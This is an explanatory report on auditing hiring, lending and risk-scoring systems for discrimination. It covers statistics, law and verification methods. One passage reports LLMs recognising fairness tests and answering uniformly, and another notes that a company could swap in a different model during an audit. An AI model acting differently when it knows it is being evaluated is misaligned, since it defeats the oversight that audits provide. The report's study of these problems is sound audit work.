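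n ≈ 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

An auditor needs about 350 cases per group to detect a ten-point gap and about 9,300 per group to tell 40% from 38%. A hospital that gets 60 applications a year from disabled nurses can't supply enough cases to detect even the ten-point gap, so an auditor who finds no significant difference there has not shown that the tool is fair.

Matching reduces the sample an auditor needs, because differences in qualifications no longer affect the comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo so rarely gave the two members of a pair different results that roughly 1,000 pairs would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting its 2.12-point gap.

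### How far the results carry

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. Again, only the names differed. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. To check that their method could detect bias, they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method recovered the large disparities well but did not reliably recover those as small as the effects in dispute.

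In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, the format affected the rankings at least as much as the names did. Candidates at the top of a list gained about a tenth of a place, an effect comparable to or larger than any they found for race. When they showed a model the same application under four names, it ranked all four equally every time. It did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties were not evidence about race in particular. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They got usable rankings only by hiding the comparison among applications of varying quality.

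An audit's result can also depend on which decision the tester measures. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. They made twelve copies of each résumé, presenting the applicant once as a man and once as a woman from each of six racial or ethnic backgrounds. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In contrast, most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews. Both studies included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but they measured different decisions and used different signals, so the findings don't strictly conflict. Keita and colleagues changed pronouns and descriptions as well as names, describing men more often as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns apart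 from the descriptions, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

Even a name is an imperfect signal, since it can also suggest class or nationality. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. An auditor should therefore try several signals and several question formats. More importantly for employers, all three hiring studies tested general-purpose models with the researchers' own instructions. The studies are evidence of what those models can do, but an employer's tool may add other instructions, filters and human decisions.

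### The legal position of uninvited auditors

Many websites' terms of service forbid false accounts and automated data collection, both of which an outside auditor may need. A company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Sandvig, who proposed ways to audit internet platforms in 2014, challenged the act with other researchers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that breaching a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the act. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to use. Neither ruling prevents a company from bringing a civil suit against an auditor who breaches its terms.

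According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), some companies had used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop auditors from gathering data. The article describes computer scientist Deb Raji's plan for an oversight board to certify outside auditors and a regulator to obtain data for them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) instead proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. An uncertified journalist would still be exposed to legal action under Raji's plan, and a voluntary promise protects researchers only from the companies that make it.

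The EU has gone further for the largest online services. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about 10% of its population. Researchers can ask a company directly for public data, but they must apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for non-public data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and make their results available to the public for free. They must also show that they need the data to study "systemic risk" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights.

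The second route has been slow. The application portal opened in October 2025, and coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) cites in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Applicants have to request data they have never seen. Companies must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller found the catalogues superficial so far. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that researchers may also need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the long application.

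*Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that requests for public data have also met delays and refusals. The Commission has begun to enforce the law on such requests and has fined the social network X. Fines under the act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that in August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to the Digital Services Act's stricter rules. The act has no category for chatbots, so the Commission listed ChatGPT as a search engine, and OpenAI had four months to comply. Article 40 covers only very large platforms and search engines, so it does not help an auditor with most hiring tools or welfare algorithms.

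### Checking that it is the same system

The system that an auditor sees may differ from the one in use.

To identify the version being audited, the developer can run the model's files through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight produces a different string, so the auditor records the string at the start and asks for it again later to check that the model hasn't changed. The hash should also cover the settings, or the hospital could raise its cut-off without anyone noticing.

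Auditors can also compare the company's data with data they collect themselves. For instance, they might ask rejected nurses for their letters and check that each rejection appears in the hospital's log. The same precaution makes sense for official research data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the public data supplied by platforms under Article 40 differs from what ordinary users see.

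A tamper-evident log makes later changes to the records visible. Each entry includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The organization that keeps the log could still rebuild the whole chain undetected unless it regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider. The log also can't reveal a decision that nobody recorded.

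A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Suppose the developer of the nursing tool wants to hide its weights, w. It first gives the auditor the model's fingerprint. The auditor then chooses an application, x, and the company returns a score, y, along with a proof that it holds weights that match the fingerprint and satisfy

C(x, w) = y

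where C is the scoring calculation. The auditor can check the proof quickly without learning w. Ordinary black-box access would also have produced a score, but the proof shows that it came from the fingerprinted model, so the company can't swap in a more lenient one during the test.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built software to manage such audits. On a desktop computer, a proof took less than a second for small models of the kind used in credit scoring, and about eight seconds for image models with up to 3.5 million weights, far fewer than the billions in large language models. Proving only a random sample of answers takes less computation, but gives statistical assurance instead of a proof for each answer.

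The proof does not establish which model the company uses on real applicants, so the company could keep producing valid proofs about the audited model while running another. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap". Closing it requires evidence from the live service, such as secure hardware that certifies which program is running or a log that ties every answer to the fingerprint. The proof also applies to a rounded copy of the model, with errors of up to about one part in a thousand, which could move a score of 59.97 above a cut-off of 60. If the auditor has the company prove that the tool's impact ratio is 0.85 on a chosen set of applications, somebody still has to show that those applications resemble the ones the hospital receives.

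## How does an audit test for discrimination?

### Treatment and outcome

Disparate treatment and disparate impact require different tests. For disparate treatment, the auditor reads the list of inputs, checks whether the deployer sets different cut-offs for different groups, and submits matched applications. Some inputs are so closely tied to a protected characteristic that using them amounts to using the characteristic. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), a law firm's report on an online lender, describes such a "close proxy" as a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic. An auditor could test the career-gap penalty in the invented hospital's hiring tool by comparing women only with women and men only with men. If nurses with gaps do the job as well as other nurses of the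 same sex, the gap only indicates who is likely to be a woman.

Disparate impact takes longer to establish. The US doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

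Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and courts now apply its disparate-impact rules in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out these steps before criticising them. Relman Colfax described much the same steps for lending in 2024.

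A failed test on the hospital's log therefore only starts a legal argument. The hospital could answer that nurses with long gaps make more mistakes in their first year, and produce records to prove it. A rejected applicant could reply that a two-week refresher course would deal with the problem and exclude fewer women.

EU law defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. The employer also has to address alternatives, because a measure isn't "necessary" if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. Under Title VII, the claimant has to prove that such an alternative exists.

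The EU has no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British law that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years' service. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought the gap too small on its face to show discrimination, but added that a smaller one could be enough if it persisted for a long time. A claimant may not need statistics, since the definition covers practices that "would" cause a disadvantage.

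Whether discrimination is direct or indirect can also depend on motive. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read, and at normal height elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin, and could be indirect discrimination otherwise. An auditor who finds that postcode strongly affects a score may therefore need the developer's emails as well as its data to tell which form applies.

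### Measuring a gap in outcomes

The impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's, gives the size of a gap but not how easily it could have arisen by chance. For that, auditors commonly use the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of a gap between the two rates that arises by chance. If the groups had equal prospects, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

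These three invented employers show how the measures can disagree:

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| Village clinic | 10 of 25 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Recruitment platform | 40,000 of 100,000 (40%) | 38,000 of 100,000 (38%) | 0.95 | 9.2 |

For the hospital group, the combined selection rate is 640 ÷ 1,800, or about 0.356, so:

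z = 0.10 ÷ √[0.356 × 0.644 × (1/1,000 + 1/800)] ≈ 4.4

The hospital group fails the four-fifths rule, and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 100,000 times. But the figures don't show what caused the gap. Suppose the group selected 60% of applicants for ward posts and 20% for surgical posts. If 500 men applied for each, it would select 300 + 100 = 400 men. If 200 women applied for ward posts and 600 for surgical posts, it would select 120 + 120 = 240 women. Men and women would have the same chance of selection for each kind of post, and the whole gap would come from which posts they applied for. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job as well as for the whole organisation.

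Whether to adjust for applicants' qualifications is more contentious. If the auditor compares only nurses with the same career gaps, the figures no longer show the effect of the penalty. For this reason, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), an earlier report on the same lender, measured disparities without adjusting for creditworthiness. Even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory alternative, and an auditor who adjusts for the criterion at the outset will not look for one.

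The village clinic has the same ratio as the hospital group, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.875, enough to pass. The figures aren't evidence that the clinic is fair either, because it had far fewer than the roughly 350 applicants per group needed to detect such a gap reliably. With numbers this small, an auditor would do better to use Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, and to combine several years of records if the tool hasn't changed.

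The recruitment platform easily passes the four-fifths rule, although its gap of two percentage points is almost certainly not due to chance. With 100,000 people in each group, nearly any difference is statistically significant, so the test is little help in judging whether the difference matters. At the men's rate, 2,000 more women would have got through. Real systems can work on this scale. According to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026), a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if one hiring platform had recommended all racial groups at equal rates.

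The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a gap too small to bring the ratio below 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. An auditor who reports only whether the ratio exceeds 0.8 therefore omits these qualifications.

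The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men. Reporting the rates themselves and the numbers of people partly avoids this problem.

### People who belong to several groups

A system can pass a test for sex and a test for race and still disadvantage Black women. In another invented example, an employer selects 100 of 200 white men, 96 of 200 white women, 25 of 50 Black men and 15 of 50 Black women. The impact ratio is 0.89 for women and 0.82 for Black applicants. But the selection rate is 30% for Black women and 50% for both white and Black men, so Black women's impact ratio is 0.60.

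Comparing Black women with white men gives a z of about 2.5, which would ordinarily be significant. But four groups make six possible pairs, and an auditor who tests all six is more likely to get a false positive. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by six, which raises the required z to about 2.64, so the difference is no longer significant. Two sexes and six racial groups make 66 pairs, and adding disability and age would leave many groups with only a few people.

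An auditor can run fewer tests by naming the groups of greatest concern beforehand, based on complaints or earlier research. Pooling several employers' records also helps, though it may hide differences between them. Sometimes the data are too poor for any test. Relman Colfax did not measure gaps for Native American or multiracial borrowers because it had to estimate each borrower's race and considered the estimates for these groups unreliable.

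The law does not always recognize discrimination that an audit finds only when it combines characteristics. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a rule could not discriminate on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation under the EU's employment directive if it did not discriminate on either ground alone.

### COMPAS and the choice of errors

An impact ratio does not measure whether the system's judgements were correct. For tools that predict behaviour, auditors often compare error rates instead, but they must then choose which errors to compare.

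The best-known dispute over how to test for discrimination concerns COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked public records to see who was charged with a new crime in the next two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had scored 5 or more. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had scored below 5. The program's errors thus tended to overstate Black defendants' risk and understate white defendants' risk.

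The developer, Northpointe, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. They argued that a given score should mean the same thing for everyone, because a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. COMPAS did reasonably well on that measure. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe attributed the gap in error rates to the two groups' different reoffending rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in ProPublica's data.

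Both sides had their arithmetic right. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out an identity that connects their figures:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool wrongly flags.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who do reoffend whom the tool misses.
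- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

In a hypothetical group of 1,200 people with a base rate of 0.5, 600 reoffend. A tool with a false negative rate of 0.3 misses 180 of them and flags 420. If its positive predictive value is 0.6, those 420 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 700 people in total, 280 of them wrongly. The other 600 people do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 280 ÷ 600, or about 0.47.

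In a second group of 1,200 people with a base rate of 0.3, a tool with the same PPV and FNR flags 252 of the 360 who reoffend. It also wrongly flags 168 of the 840 who do not, for a total of 420 flags and a false positive rate of 0.20. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders.

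When base rates differ, no useful tool that produces some false positives can have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups. The developer could make the false positive rates equal by raising the cut-off for the group with the higher base rate. The tool would then miss more reoffenders in that group, and a flag would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending depending on the person's race. Setting cut-offs by race is also disparate treatment.

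The identity does not settle who was right about COMPAS. In Northpointe's favour, a gap in false positive rates can appear even when a court applies the same standard to everyone, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the tool is harsher on one group. ProPublica's measure, however, shows how often defendants who would not have reoffended are rated high risk and may go to jail as a result, a harm that remains even if the score is equally reliable for both races.

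The base rates may also be inaccurate, because ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on criminal records, which count only the offences that police discovered. If police in Broward County were more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates came from policing, and both sides' figures are wrong to an unknown degree. Auditors rarely have an independent measure of crime comparable to the medical records that Obermeyer and colleagues used.

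An auditor has to choose a fairness criterion and defend the choice, and the most convincing defence is based on how the decision affects people. Wrongful flags are the main harm if a high score can keep someone in jail, but missed cases may matter more if it leads to a place on a drug treatment programme. The auditor should choose before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find some measure on which a client does well. Publishing the other measures too lets readers who would have chosen differently reach their own conclusions.

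### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

Upstart runs a lending platform that uses machine learning to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early, based partly on their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but in December it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor, with help from statisticians. Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance test scores.

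The monitor found no quantitative evidence that individual inputs were acting as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor saw no sign that this was the main reason they were useful. The monitor tested inputs only one at a time, so it could have missed proxies that a machine-learning model forms by combining several harmless inputs.

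The approval rates were less reassuring. The monitor compared each group with a control group, such as non-Hispanic white applicants, and looked further only if a gap was statistically significant and the impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than four-fifths. The ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022. Women were also less likely to be approved, but their ratio stayed above the threshold. Relman Colfax stressed that such a gap is common in credit models and doesn't by itself break the law. It assumed, without examining the question, that Upstart could justify the model as a business necessity.

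They then searched for an alternative by adjusting the model's settings and trying different combinations of inputs. An alternative was acceptable only if it did not create a significant new gap for another group, become much less accurate for any group, or perform "meaningfully worse" overall. The last condition caused the dispute.

A model's measured error varies with the data used to test it. The monitor estimated this variation for Upstart's existing model at about 10 points on the company's own error scale, and proposed accepting any alternative whose error was no more than 10 points higher. One alternative, Model 2, had an error 4.8 points higher and improved approval rates for Black applicants. Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was 15.3 points higher, so the monitor did not recommend it.

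The monitor also estimated the financial effects of the changes, assuming the existing model's predictions were exactly right. Under Model 2, 3.7% more applicants would take out loans, which would increase Upstart's fees, but the lenders and investors funding the loans would expect 3.6% less profit. Model 4 would lead to 10.5% more loans and 12.2% less profit. Model 2 predicted defaults essentially as well as the existing model, so its extra error mainly affected predictions of early repayment.

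Upstart objected that the monitor was making the wrong comparison. Upstart tests two models on the same data and measures the difference between them directly. This method is more sensitive because an unusual batch of borrowers, whose effect largely cancels out, affects both models. A model could be reliably worse than another while its results still fall within the other's normal range. Upstart said its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible because its investors were highly sensitive to credit risk.

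Upstart's method is better for detecting a difference, but the monitor was asking whether the difference would matter once the model was in use. In one experiment, the monitor trained a standard model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than the standard model on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small advantages in development can fade when conditions change. However, the monitor had used some later data to design the alternative, and nobody could know how rejected applicants would have repaid.

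Relman Colfax, the monitor, also objected that a lender following Upstart's position would rarely adopt an alternative model, because it would reject any that performed even slightly worse than its current one. Developers tune a model to do as well as possible on a chosen measure, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on it. The firm conceded that a court might nonetheless agree with Upstart.

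Upstart and the monitor never resolved this disagreement. Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a new search technique but, because of the operating costs, planned to use it to reduce approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not validate that technique. It also could not ask Upstart to adopt Model 2, because the company had replaced the model under study before the monitor finished.

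### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December the Justice Department rescinded parts of its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has deleted its guidance on testing hiring algorithms for adverse impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

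The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government, went further on 9 June 2026. In a memo to the EEOC, it concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent. The Office reasons that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear a lawsuit will make decisions by race to even out their results. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

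The Office would keep disparate impact only to uncover probable intentional discrimination, with three limits. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The person suing would need strong evidence that the particular practice caused the disparity, and would also have to prove that an alternative with less impact was equally effective. A reasonable doubt about the alternative's cost or effectiveness would defeat the claim.

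Under the Uniform Guidelines, a hospital whose hiring tool had an adverse impact would normally need a validation study, such as one showing that the tool's scores predict job performance. The memo objects that one type of study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. Under the Office's reading, the hospital could defend the penalty for career gaps by giving a plausible reason to prefer recent experience. The dispute over Upstart's models concerned lending, which the memo does not cover, but the same standard would strongly favour Upstart.

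The memo also makes it harder to act on an audit. The Office regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance, which could include choosing a model because it selects more Black applicants. But the Office also treats refusing an equally effective alternative as a sign of discrimination, so an employer might face a claim whichever model it chose. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the memo could complicate decisions about whether to keep testing.

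The Office's reading is open to challenge. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to make employers prove "business necessity", and "rational, convenient, or helpful" is a generous interpretation of "necessity". The Office relies on the principle that courts should avoid readings that would make a statute unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court has never held that disparate-impact liability under Title VII is unconstitutional.

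Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the memo binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all of them, while the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC. The memo doesn't bind courts or change the statute, and workers can still sue. It also still allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, so an employer that stops measuring its selection rates may learn of a problem only after others do.

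State and local laws also remain in force. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias and what it did about the results. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has since October 2026 barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios for some hiring tools.

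### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US test of these rules for AI is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after employers using the software rejected him more than 100 times. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026) reported that some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs argue points to automated screening. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

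In 2024 the court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, which could make a developer liable for decisions its customers make. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. The Office of Legal Counsel's memo expressly does not cover age discrimination law. Workday has argued that this law protects existing employees from disparate impact, but not job applicants, and HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts have taken that view.

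According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Judge Lin reasoned that if Workday applied a single policy, statistics could prove that policy's overall effect even if some employers showed no gap. Workday denies that there was a single policy. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises filings of 10 November 2026 in which Workday pointed out that the case concerns three features, built by two companies, which each customer switches on and configures separately. The objection has some statistical force because, as with the invented hospital group, figures pooled across many jobs can show a gap that exists in none of them, or hide one that does exist.

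The case also shows that nobody can calculate the impact ratio for age without applicants' ages and a log of whom the software scored. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

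Workday makes its own comparison, noting that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that a rejection must have come from the AI, but it does not test for age discrimination, because most applicants for most jobs fail with or without software. A proper test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers to see whether the gap was wider where the features were on.

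In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims of discrimination by race, sex and disability as well as age. Workday opposes this and wants the court to break up the existing age action. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

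## How do audits and privacy law bear on each other?

Auditors check whether organisations comply with privacy law, but that law can also make other audits harder. To compare how a system treats different groups, an auditor needs to know who belongs to them, and privacy law restricts the use of some of that information.

The main rules in Europe come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data only on the controller's instructions. When the hypothetical hospital scores nursing applications, it is the controller and the software company is its processor. But if the company uses those applications to improve the tool it sells to all its customers, it becomes a controller too.

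### Going through the data

An auditor can check the hospital's privacy compliance one data field at a time. For each field, the hospital has to name a legal basis, such as a legal obligation, consent, or a "legitimate interest" that the applicant's own interests don't override. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because applicants may not feel free to refuse. The hospital also has to state a purpose for each field. If it collected addresses to send letters, using postcodes in the score is a new purpose, and the hospital must show that it is compatible with the original one.

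Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. The auditor could ask the developer to retrain the tool without postcodes. If the retrained tool predicts job performance just as well, the hospital will struggle to justify keeping the postcodes. If accuracy drops slightly, the case is harder to judge, because the GDPR sets no threshold for how much extra accuracy justifies using more personal data.

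Retention is easier to test. If the hospital's policy is to delete rejected applications after a year, the auditor checks the date of the oldest one in the database, the backups, and the developer's copies.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Such processing includes systematic, extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. The controller must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. An auditor checks that the assessment is dated before the system went live and that the promised measures exist.

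### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

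In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a company that produces a credit score is itself making an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. It had also warned of a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the agency would have no decision to explain and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked.

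An auditor can measure how strongly the hospital draws on a score, although the judges set no percentage. If recruiters reject nearly every nurse below the cut-off, the software company, as well as the hospital, may be making automated decisions. The practice batch with altered scores would be better evidence of this than the log. In the United States, Workday argues in its defence that its customers decide whom to reject. This resembles SCHUFA's defence, though it arises under different law.

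### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers.

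The Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave the nurse a right to have the company explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula alone is not enough, because most people couldn't follow it. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. She scored 55 against a cut-off of 60, and could learn that she would have scored 70 without her year away from work.

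An auditor can check that explanation by resubmitting the application without the gap. The check is worth making because explanations can be misleading. According to the Vienna court, the information Dun & Bradstreet supplied suggested that the customer was creditworthy, although the actual profile had led to the refusal.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Austria's rule generally denying access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The authority can demand all the information it needs, but this procedure doesn't help a private auditor, who depends on the contract or on tools such as zero-knowledge proofs that let a company keep its weights hidden. Even an accurate explanation of one refusal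 doesn't show whether the system refuses women more often than men.

### The UK's audits of hiring tools

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited consenting developers and providers of AI hiring tools between August 2023 and May 2024. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) covers tools that searched for candidates, scored CVs or assessed people through games and interviews. The auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed staff. Their stated method did not include running the tools, so their findings on bias mostly concern how the companies tested for it.

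The auditors made 296 recommendations and added 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the other 3% in part.

Some companies built databases from millions of people's profiles on social media and job networking sites, usually without those people's knowledge. Several intended to keep the profiles forever. One said publicly that it kept them for a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so most of the database never expired. An auditor who checked only the published policy would have passed the company.

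Most of the companies reused applicants' data to train and test their tools, and many couldn't show that this was compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. Some wrongly described themselves as processors and tried to pass all responsibility to the employers. One company's privacy policy referred applicants to the employers' policies, which referred them back to the company's.

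Most had written an impact assessment before using their tool on personal data, but some wrote one afterwards or just before the auditors arrived. One had not reviewed its assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool. Almost none had asked the wider public for its views.

The regulator gave two slightly different accounts of the follow-up. In the report, it says it went back to companies with significant outstanding problems and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" its recommendations. In a press statement, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies had implemented the recommended actions. It did not name the companies, so outsiders can't easily check which account is more accurate.

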